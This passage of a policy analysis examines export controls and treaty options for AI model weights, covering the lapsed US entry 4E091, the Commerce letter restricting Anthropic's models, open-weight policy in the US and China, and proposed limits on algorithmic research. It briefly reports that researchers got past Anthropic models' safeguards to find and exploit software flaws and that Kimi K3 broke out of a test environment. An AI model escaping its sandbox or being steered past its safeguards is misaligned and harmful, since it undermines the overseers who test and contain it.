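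After Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2025, GAO, which investigates the executive branch for Congress, considered whether a press release that suspends a rule counts as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to reject it.

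Commerce argued that the Act did not apply because the press release only marked the start of a process and informed the public about how the department would use its enforcement discretion. It cited an earlier GAO decision that a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally was not a rule subject to the Act. GAO rejected the comparison in its decision of 12 May 2026. The prosecution policy had changed how prosecutors used their resources but not anyone's legal duties, whereas Commerce had set aside an entire body of duties for everyone subject to them, including the need for a licence to export weights. GAO found a closer match in a January 2026 decision about credit unions, where a regulator had used a press statement to drop a reporting requirement. GAO concluded that the suspension was a rule and that Commerce had to send it to Congress.

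GAO also found that Commerce had promised to repeal the Diffusion Rule but had taken none of the steps needed to do so, so the rule remained legally in effect. The decision did not order Commerce to enforce it. Exporters were therefore still legally bound by a rule that Commerce had publicly said it would not enforce.

Six months later, on 15 November 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule that rescinds the Diffusion Rule and, with it, entry 4E091. WilmerHale explained three days later that the rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register. The rule also restricts remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. BIS described it in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

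### A listing that nobody enforced

The entry was on the US list for 22 months, but in practice exporters never had to apply for a licence. Compliance was not required for the first four months, and nobody enforced the entry after that. It therefore produced no evidence on the questions that matter most for a treaty, such as whether companies would count their training operations honestly, how often they would dispute a classification, or how long licences would take.

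The US control also provides no evidence about theft. Licensing could only have stopped transfers that a company chose to make, because thieves don't apply for licences. The security conditions were the part aimed at theft, but operators had until January 2026 to meet them, eight months after Commerce stopped enforcing the rule. Arguing that listing weights failed in the United States would require showing that the control did badly while it was in force, which nobody can do.

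The case shows that a government can define a class of weights in about a page of law and attach security duties to it. The drafters wrote workable rules for distillation, compressed copies and models trained abroad, though they muddled some numbers. But the definition relied on American bodies to settle doubtful cases. A treaty would need an institution that both the United States and China trusted to decide which open model was the most capable and how much computing it would take to match it.

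The episode is more discouraging about how long a listing lasts. BIS created the entry without inviting comments beforehand, because export rules are exempt from the usual procedure, and the next administration suspended it with a press release. Leaving a treaty takes a formal step, but a member could instead do what the US did, keeping the listed duties in its law while telling officials not to enforce them. In early 2026, a foreign inspector who read only the US regulations would have found a worldwide licence requirement for advanced weights that officials were not enforcing. Inspectors would therefore have to ask for licence decisions and security assessments as well as the text of the law.

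Supporters of listing can reply that the entry fell because it was part of an unpopular rule about chips, and that a separate control on weights might have survived. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Commerce had 18 months to drop the rest of the rule and keep the entry on weights, and it did not.

### The letter to Anthropic

The administration had declined to enforce 4E091, but it later moved to control who could use advanced models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, calls the step unprecedented.

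The letter was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to notify one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards. Users could then have the models find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

Anthropic said that it could not, at short notice, block foreigners alone. It therefore switched the models off for everyone, including Americans at home. The letter and the list entry differed in almost every respect:

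| | Entry 4E091 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Weights of any closed model that met the description | One company's Mythos and Fable models |
| Use by foreigners over a network | No licence | Licence needed |
| Foreign employees of the US developer | Permanent employees exempt | Licence needed |
| Companies from friendly countries | Exempt if they met security conditions | No exemption |
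| Form | Public rule, open to comment after issue | Letter to a single company |

GAO had decided a month earlier that the Diffusion Rule was still law, but the letter relied on other powers. Even if fully enforced, entry 4E091 would not have done what Commerce wanted. The danger came from people sending requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, and the entry did not restrict such requests. Commerce therefore had to treat access itself as an export, which the 2025 rule had avoided.

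Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter about Mythos 5. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It gave no exemption for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

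For two weeks, until its staff were exempted, Anthropic needed a licence before its own foreign engineers could work on its most advanced models. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned in 2025 that excluding foreign researchers would drive talent abroad, and 4E091 had avoided the problem with a single sentence.

### The disputed legal grounds

The letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

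Mayer Brown sees difficulties with both. It thinks the reported hacking abilities give BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the military-intelligence provision is tied to specific countries, while the letter applied to every foreigner, including a Canadian at a Canadian company.

It is also unclear what item the letter controlled. The Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. If the letter controlled the models themselves as technology, it was the first US measure to do so. But in export law, "technology" means information about another item, and the letter did not identify one.

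The claim that remote access is an export departs furthest from earlier practice. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that customers do not receive an export when they use software over a network without receiving the software or its source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS did not yet have that power. BIS had lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026.

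Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the letter struck down and its enforcement blocked, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, was still pending in early July 2026. A ruling for the company could limit BIS to controlling transfers of weights, software and technical information, and leave regulation of network access to Congress.

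Mayer Brown describes two readings of the letter. On the broad reading, any company that sells AI services online to foreigners, or employs foreigners to maintain its systems, might need licences. On the narrow reading, BIS was responding to the dangerous abilities of particular models and made no claim over AI models in general. The firm suggests that BIS could resolve the doubt by identifying the technical features that make a model worrying and publishing a control in the export list's temporary category for new items that have no entry of their own. Developers would then know the threshold in advance, as they did under 4E091, instead of learning from a letter that their model had crossed it.

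## Published and open-weight models: exempt, include or hold back

In June 2026 the Commerce Department was able to shut off two of Anthropic's models with a letter because Anthropic ran them on its own servers. The same letter would have had little effect on an open-weight model, because users run their own copies. A treaty list therefore needs a rule for published weights. It could exempt them, as entry 4E091 did. It could cover them like any other weights, so that a state gains nothing by publishing them. Or it could regulate publication and require a test to determine whether a developer may release a model now, later or never.

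Supporters of each rule accept that nobody can recall a published file. Those who would exempt published weights conclude that controlling them is pointless, while those who would hold models back conclude that control has to come before release.

### Reasons to leave published weights alone

The June letter gave supporters of open models a very good example. The National Law Review reports that at a G7 lunch that month, attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French president Emmanuel Macron warned about a country that can "turn off the switch" overnight. He said it would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. Anthropic's Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, while a firm running an open model on its own machines would have kept access throughout.

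Open weights also let countries without a leading developer start from someone else's work. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, was partly funded by a Japanese government programme but turned out to be based on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Alibaba's Qwen. This gives Japan and Singapore only partial independence. Nobody can take back the versions they already have, but better ones will come only if Chinese companies keep publishing.

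Another argument for published models is competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from a US think tank, points out that any company with servers can offer a published model to customers, so rival hosts push the price towards the cost of the computing. NTIA notes that hospitals and banks can run such a model without sending private data to its developer. Nvidia and its partners in a security alliance argue that defenders need models they can inspect and adapt, although Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that Nvidia also sells the chips on which people run them. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, arguing that a government that favours closed development is a greater danger than open models.

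In July 2024 NTIA proposed a way to weigh such benefits against the risks. It would count a risk against open weights only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from models already published. The last condition supports exempting old models, since restricting files that are already widely available prevents very little harm, but not new models, which may be more dangerous than any published so far. NTIA also warned that having one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another.

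NTIA saw that its method might produce the evidence for holding a model back only after the model's release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. This problem remains, and a government that waits for proof of harm from an open model will get that proof only when the harm occurs.

### Two governments that favour openness, with conditions

US policy since then has mostly left open models unrestricted. BIS exempted published weights from entry 4E091, and the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the entry, including its coverage of foreign models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Earlier that year, on 4 August, the White House showed companies a plan for testing advanced models before release. The plan exempts American open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open'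 models* (2026).

*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the tests are voluntary and cover closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. An executive order of June 2026 allows the government access up to 30 days before release. Officials may review open models later if their abilities jump. The plan makes sense because the strongest American models are closed. But it leaves out open models, which, unlike closed ones, a developer cannot withdraw after release.

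In November a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models, according to a Reuters report reproduced in HeadTopics' *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* (2026). The administration is less supportive of Chinese ones. Officials have discussed making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, but have not restricted the models.

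China has also moved towards control, although most of its leading developers publish their model weights. In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged the world to "encourage open source and openness". Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) cautions against reading too much into this, because Xi's next point was a demand for security and controllability. Earlier that month, officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

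A draft followed on 16 October. In Announcement 48, China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the main entry for large models. It covers the weights and the private engineering behind them if the model passes any one of three marks:

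- 10²⁶ training operations, the same number as in 4E091;
- two trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten on some recognised ranking.

The ministry's treatment of open models differs from the American one in a way that would matter for a treaty. Under the US entry, developers could publish without permission. The Chinese draft also leaves out technology that is already public, but it treats a new open release of a covered model as an export that needs a licence. The ministry promises to grant that licence automatically, more or less on filing, according to the answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). An automatic licence is not much of an obstacle, but the government still learns who is about to publish what, and the ministry could later stop granting licences automatically.

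The easing was not yet in force in mid-November, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned its clients in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Since 16 October, however, exporters have had to register before exporting. On 22 October a social media account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

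### Four to eight months behind

The value of any control on closed weights depends on how soon someone publishes a model that is just as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged by about four months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, has reported longer gaps for some Chinese models. According to the National Law Review, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about six months behind in July.

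These figures are not directly comparable, because CAISI judged single models and Epoch estimated a lag for open models as a group. The gap also varies by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July, was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A leaderboard is weaker evidence than a government evaluation, but a model that trails by months in general ability may trail by only weeks in a particular skill.

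Suppose a treaty lists a new closed model on 1 January and exempts published ones. If open models lag closed ones by four to eight months, an open model of the same ability appears between May and September. After that, people can download the ability that the listing was meant to control. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations once a year, so on that timetable a state might not file its first report on the closed model until after the open one appeared. Four to eight months could still be enough to fix software flaws that the model can find. The delay would help less against biological misuse, because new vaccines and better laboratory rules usually take longer.

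The lag could also grow if developers publish less, and there have been signs of that since July. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. But *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max when it launched the model on 16 November. Alibaba has promised smaller versions, which will presumably be weaker. A single withheld flagship doesn't establish a trend, but it matters because Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models in the world.

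### Why some would list published weights anyway

Exempting published weights rewards the conduct that a list is meant to prevent. If an employee posted a Tier 1 model from the illustrative entry above, all of the state's duties towards it would end at once because the state had failed to protect it. Sarin, by contrast, stays on Schedule 1 even if someone gives it away.

China's draft excludes whatever is already public, so, as ChinaTalk points out, developers may already have a small incentive to publish large models before the final version takes effect. This is an inference from the draft's text, and no developer has said that it published early for this reason.

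The security argument for keeping open models on the list has also become stronger. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They also report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not go on to attack other companies' websites. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that capable open models could help people use public scientific information to make biological weapons. He also has a commercial interest, because open models compete with Anthropic's.

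The duties are hard to apply to published models. The National Law Review reports more than a billion downloads of the Qwen family. If Tier 1 covered a published model like that, every university with a copy would hold a listed item, and its government would have to put the university's server behind SL4 security or break the treaty. All members would be in breach on the first day, including those that had opposed the release. They could still meet the duty to declare, but the declaration would give the other side no new information because the model is public.

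A list could instead use thresholds, as the chemical schedules do, to exempt ordinary holders of published weights while keeping duties on the developer and on companies that run the model for large numbers of people. This form of inclusion is workable, but it controls those few organisations rather than the weights themselves.

### How one open release lifts the control everywhere

Because entry 4E091 also exempted closed models no better than the best published one, its effective threshold was the larger of two numbers:

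T = max(10²⁶, P)

Here P is the number of operations needed to match the most capable published model using the best published methods. Suppose a treaty copies the clause and four closed models exist. A company then publishes a model for which P is 5 × 10²⁶.

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the open release | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model 1 | 9 × 10²⁶ | Listed | Listed |
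| American model 2 | 4 × 10²⁶ | Listed | Free |
| Chinese model | 3 × 10²⁶ | Listed | Free |
| French model | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Listed | Free |

One company's release exempts three models in three countries, along with every model later trained with fewer than 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the US wording, P can rise with each stronger release but never falls. If another company then publishes a model that raises P to 10²⁷, the last model in the table also comes off the list.

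P can differ from the amount of computing the publisher used. If a developer wasted half its computing on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, publishing that model would raise the threshold only to about 2.5 × 10²⁶. A developer with a secret and very efficient method could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that others would need 5 × 10²⁶ to match. Publishing that model would lift the control on closed models that took far more computing to train.

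The clause also compares models on general tests. A closed model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations might be much better at virology than the published model and still come off the list because the published model is better at mathematics and coding. That may be acceptable in an export rule about broad technological advantage, but it would be a serious defect in a treaty prompted by concerns about virology.

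Chinese releases had probably not moved the ratchet by October 2026. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. P could have passed 10²⁶ only if matching those models with published methods took at least five times the computing their developers used. China's draft instead leaves updates to officials, and the ministry says it will remove technologies from the list as they fall behind.

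### When one member prefers to publish

The ratchet is a sensible shortcut in an export list, because BIS could write the rule for its own exporters and change it if it didn't like the result. In a treaty, the same clause would give each member a power that the others might not want it to have. States can change the chemical schedules only through a procedure in which every member can take part, whereas the ratchet would let a single company change the schedule for everyone by publishing a model's weights.

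A treaty might join a country whose companies lead and sell access to closed models with one whose companies trail and publish theirs. The trailing country gives up less by publishing, because customers would pay less for its models anyway, and it gains users abroad. Each strong release also raises the treaty's threshold, so the trailing country no longer has to declare or secure its own closed models that fall below it. The leading country's older models come off the list at the same time, but its newest model stays listed, so it carries most of the remaining duties.

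The leading country would anticipate this and might reject the clause or the whole treaty. The publishing country could fairly reply that, without the clause, a closed model would need guards and inspectors while an equally capable one was available on a public website, so the treaty would impose burdens that protect nobody.

Negotiators could narrow the clause to soften the conflict:

- An open release could lift only the ban on transfers and leave the duties to declare and secure closed models in place.
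- It could free a closed model only if the published one matches it on the abilities the treaty is about, such as virology or hacking.
- It could count only if the developer had tested the model first and told the other members.

The last change matters most because it stops a reckless release from relaxing the rules. It also covers theft. If stolen weights counted as published, a thief could change what the schedule controls. If they don't count, the developer of an equivalent closed model has to keep paying for security even though similar weights are already available. That is unfair to the developer, but the members can fix it by a vote, which is better than having a theft change the rules automatically.

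It is less clear than it was a year ago whether China or the United States would be the one seeking to exempt open models from controls. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, but Beijing is building a licensing system for them. The White House praises open models and wants more American ones.

### Regulating the release itself

The hold-back option would control models at publication because that is the last step anyone can prevent. Developers would test each model before publishing it. They would release a model well below the danger threshold at once, delay one near the threshold while defenders prepare, and keep one above it closed. The strict version is Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed agreement not to release models whose abilities exceed certain levels.

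The test for a published model would have to differ from the usual one for a closed model, whose developer can rely on refusals and monitoring. Users can remove a published model's refusals, and nobody monitors how they use it. Testers would therefore need to train the refusals away before measuring what the model can do. They would also have to allow for improvements that users make later, which is partly guesswork.

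Partial forms of holding back already exist. Releasing a model to vetted researchers before the public is an old idea, though NTIA noted in 2024 that research on a release's social effects can take weeks, months or sometimes years. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service in mid-July and published the weights about ten days later, which gave outsiders a short time to examine the model while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. The Manhattan Institute suggests giving American developers legal protection to cooperate on security if they publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed independent risk evaluations. The institute intends this to produce more open models.

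Chinese companies have started to hold back voluntarily. Ding and Anderson report that after the October draft proposed an export ban on certain AI hacking tools, Tencent cut the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai had carried out security reviews before it opened GLM-5.3 in August, and it warned organisations about flaws in their systems. It is unclear how well such cuts will last. An ability is harder to restore when the developer has left it out of training than when the developer has only trained the model to refuse, and outsiders can't easily tell which a company has done.

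Critics of testing before release worry that a government able to delay publication could also protect its favourite companies or suppress a model whose answers it dislikes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Washington in 2026 to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight tools, in a letter that Microsoft and Palantir also signed. Under an international rule, a delay would also last only as long as the least cautious publisher allowed. If five companies wait six months and a sixth publishes at once, the five lose customers and the public gets the model anyway.

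That problem is smaller than it would be for ordinary software, because few companies can publish a model near the frontier. Homeland Security News Wire names five Chinese developers that release capable models every few months, and one government has authority over all of them. This makes a rule easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. A US–China agreement to delay open releases would at present restrict mainly Chinese companies, which have used those releases to win users abroad despite American chip controls. Beijing would want something substantial in return. Obvious candidates are American restraint with closed models and looser chip controls, though Washington would find the second hard to accept.

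### Duties on hosts after release

Some duties could still apply after publication, because most people get open models from a few places and run the large ones on rented machines. Hugging Face, a New York company, runs the best-known model-sharing site. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, along with smaller specialists, run open models for customers. No arms-control treaty places duties on any of these companies, so the table below is a sketch of the duties one might include.

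| Duty | Who would carry it | What it could achieve | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a listed model on notice | Sharing sites | Makes the file harder to find | Existing copies, file-sharing networks, sites in non-member states |
| Look for renamed or altered copies | Sharing sites | Catches simple attempts to repost | Heavily retrained or merged versions |
| Check who is renting large amounts of computing to run it | Cloud companies | Limits use on a large scale | Groups with their own chips |
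| Report serious misuse | Cloud companies | Warns other members | Anything run privately |

Removing a model from the main hosting sites makes it harder to obtain, even though existing copies remain. GitHub, the code-sharing company, told NTIA that material posted online is obscure by default and spreads through platforms that help people find it. Removal will deter a curious teenager, but it will hardly slow an intelligence service or a competent criminal group, either of which may have downloaded the file on the first day.

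Altered copies are harder to find than exact ones. A site can compare a file's digital fingerprint with that of a listed model, but any compression or further training changes the fingerprint, so sites would have to look for other evidence, such as the model's structure. Inspectors had to read the configuration files to show that Rakuten AI 3.0 was based on DeepSeek V3, even though Rakuten was not a criminal trying to hide it. Qwen is the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derived models on Hugging Face, so a notice against one popular model could lead to thousands of such checks.

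Duties on cloud companies reach further, for as long as the best models are very large. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the size of Qwen4-Max, takes up 2.4 terabytes at one byte each. A high-end consumer graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes:

2.4 × 10¹² ÷ (32 × 10⁹) = 75 cards

Compression to half a byte per parameter reduces this to about 38 cards, still far more than most people own. A user who accepts very slow answers can keep the weights in ordinary memory, but an attacker who wants to run thousands of copies at once needs a data centre, usually one owned by someone else. NTIA similarly observed in 2024 that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

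The cloud company would still have to know which model its customer is running. Many rent out bare machines and don't monitor what runs on them, partly because customers pay for that privacy. A treaty could require checks only above a certain amount of rented computing, which would spare ordinary customers but miss attackers who split their orders among several providers. The checks would miss small models altogether, because a model compact enough for a laptop needs no host once someone has downloaded it. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

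## The case for restricting algorithmic research as well

Even if a treaty guarded every closed model and regulated every open release, dangerous abilities could still spread because other developers can train their own models. How many can afford to do so depends partly on their methods. If a better method cuts the computing needed to train a model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, many more companies can train one, even if nobody steals or publishes any weights. The illustrative entry above sorts models by test results, so it would still cover the new companies' models. But treaty members would then have to find and guard perhaps fifty holders, rather than the five to ten Belfield expected.

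*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for restricting research too. This is the draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team mentioned earlier. It would halt work on superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research, because its drafters think a limit on computing would not hold by itself.

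### How better methods get round a limit on computing

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. Take a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold in both the former US entry and China's draft list. After ten years on that trend, it would need:

10²⁶ ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹

That is about a sixth of the level at which the draft treaty starts to monitor training. By the draft's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do the work in a little over a day. The trend may not last ten years, but anyone planning a halt for decades has to allow for it.

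Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the same estimate. After another jump of that size, a developer within the 10²⁴ limit could match what takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations today, which is more than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The treaty's members might get little warning. Scher and colleagues add that a different approach to AI might need so few chips that a limit on computing would not restrict it.

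This argument assumes that research would continue at the same pace under such a limit, which is uncertain because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives evidence on both sides. An earlier study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that about half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or roughly 10²¹ operations, a tenth of the draft's monitoring threshold. But several of the most important innovations bring different benefits in small and large training runs, so a team with few chips can't tell whether they are worth using. Scher says nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing slows research.

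Even among proposals for a halt, the value of a research ban is in doubt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a ban on specific lines of algorithmic research among its options, but its passage on governance plans describes such restrictions as helpful but perhaps unnecessary for delaying dangerous AI by decades. With algorithms improving threefold a year, that view looks optimistic unless limits on chips also slowed the research. In the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters accept that governments may prefer smaller steps that leave research running for now, but advise against this because they think the situation is already out of hand.

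### What the draft would restrict

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose models towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing needed to build one;
- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the treaty's thresholds;
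- advances in the manufacture of AI chips and their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The article applies to every approach to AI, because a treaty limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to race ahead with something else.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The treaty body may also permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and safety evaluations. Prompting falls outside the draft's definition of training methods because it doesn't change a model's weights. The commentary on Article VIII is stricter and counts better ways of running a finished model as algorithmic progress that the ban would need to cover.

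A division of the treaty body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to ban prohibited research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Each member would send a representative to the division, and researchers could ask it for rulings. The head of the treaty body could move a boundary immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto any decision. The procedure for routine changes is less clear, because Article VIII refers to Article III for it, but Article III omits research restrictions from the list of articles whose technical details the body may propose to change.

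The draft leaves most of the difficult decisions to the division. It does not quantify "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically", and it defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A researcher with a new method of ordering training data cannot measure whether the method brings such a system closer.

### A recipe, a class of methods or a whole field

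A treaty list could name algorithmic knowledge at three levels of generality. The entries below are again only illustrations.

| What the list names | How an entry might read | Harmless work it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| A training recipe | The unpublished data mixture, settings and procedure used to train any Tier 1 model | Auditors repeating part of a training run; the developer's own engineers reusing settings in a small medical model |
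| A class of methods | Any method that halves the computing needed to train a general-purpose model to a given test score | Cheaper training for a university's small language model; a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, which weather forecasters also need |
| A field of research | Research intended to improve the training of general-purpose models | Most academic work on language models, including work on languages that current models handle badly |

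The training recipe for a listed model is the easiest to define because the control-list entry can name the model without describing how its developer trained it. US export rules similarly control technology "required" for a listed item. But the entry protects little beyond that one recipe, because a rival who learns the general idea behind it can write another with different data and settings.

A control-list entry for a class of methods can specify the result without describing how to achieve it. But nobody knows whether a method halves the computing needed until someone has tried it, and by then the forbidden knowledge exists. To deal with this, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require each state to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

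Listing a field stops the work before there are any results, so it catches the most harmless research. A draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, comes close to listing a field. Its definition of "algorithmic improvement" includes any advance in AI algorithms, architectures or techniques that reduces the computing, data or time required. A better way of splitting Amharic text into tokens would probably qualify, because a model could then learn Amharic with less computing. Scher himself acknowledged in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

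### Why a precise entry teaches the method

Drafters could avoid some of this vagueness by describing the dangerous method itself. The problem with this is easiest to see with a real method, the mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every weight helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token.

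Take the earlier example of a trillion-weight model that reaches 10²⁶ operations by using all its weights on 17 trillion tokens. If it uses only a tenth of them for each token, and N in the formula 6 × N × D counts only the weights in use, the same text costs:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

The model that uses only some of its weights usually does somewhat worse than one of the same size that uses all of them, but better than an ordinary model with only 100 billion weights.

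Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in the early 1990s and the method is now common, so listing it today would reveal nothing. But suppose that a company had discovered it privately last month and the treaty's members wanted to stop it spreading. Inspectors reading a developer's code would need to know what to look for, so the entry might read:

*Neural networks in which a trained router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, where training penalises the router for overusing any of them.*

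An engineer who read that sentence would know how to divide the network and choose among its parts. She would also learn about the penalty. Without it, a router tends to send nearly everything to the same few experts, a problem that could take her weeks to solve. She would still need to find good settings and get data and chips, but the entry would have given her the idea that the list was meant to protect.

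A vaguer entry, such as "networks that use only part of their weights for each input", reveals less but is still a strong hint, and it also covers phone software that skips parts of a network to save battery. An entry covering "methods that greatly reduce training computation" reveals nothing, but a programmer can't tell from it whether her code breaks the law. The chemical schedules avoid this trade-off because they name substances, not ways to make them.

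The members could keep the entries secret, but AI researchers would need to know which experiments to avoid. The START I nuclear treaty of 1991 had a classified agreement on the locations of weapons, but missile crews didn't need to read it to obey the treaty. The governments would also have to show the entries to each other, so the treaty would give Beijing any listed method discovered in California.

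Scher and colleagues partly avoid the problem with a list of permitted techniques. Under Article IV, a training run above 10²² operations may use only methods on this list, and American and Chinese inspectors check the code on site before training starts. The list reveals nothing new because its methods are already familiar, but it also bars harmless new methods until the treaty body adds them. The inspectors also see whatever the developer has written, and although they may not take files away, they can remember ideas.

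The permitted list doesn't apply to smaller runs, where many innovations begin. For those runs, the draft relies on the research ban and on researchers asking for rulings when they are unsure. Those rulings can leak information too, because a researcher who is told that her half-formed idea is prohibited learns from experts that it would probably work.

### Secrecy duties on developers

A treaty could instead adopt the 2025 US rule's duty to protect training techniques, which the rule imposed without describing them. The treaty might apply that duty to developers of Tier 1 models and also make them submit research on training for review before publishing it, while allowing the research to continue.

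Scher includes both measures in his list of ways to support a research ban. He argues that if the leading companies neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind. That would delay a secret project at first, but it wouldn't provide ongoing assurance that the project hadn't advanced.

He also notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. The network limit that would make stealing a one-terabyte model take 93 days would let a thief send out a page describing a training method in a few hundredths of a second. The duty would therefore depend far more on vetting, employment contracts and prosecutions than on network hardware.

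Review before publication lets officials decide case by case without publishing their criteria. But an international office would let American and Chinese officials read each other's unpublished work, so each country would probably insist on reviewing its own. A duty of silence would also require a bigger change from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which have all published papers on how they built their models, than from the several American companies that disclose much less.

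Secrecy would suit governments that mainly want to keep powerful AI away from criminals and weaker states. It wouldn't satisfy MIRI, whose draft is meant to stop the leading developers as well. It also makes inspection harder, because the more closely a company guards its methods, the less willing it will be to show inspectors its training code.

### Objections and the replies to them

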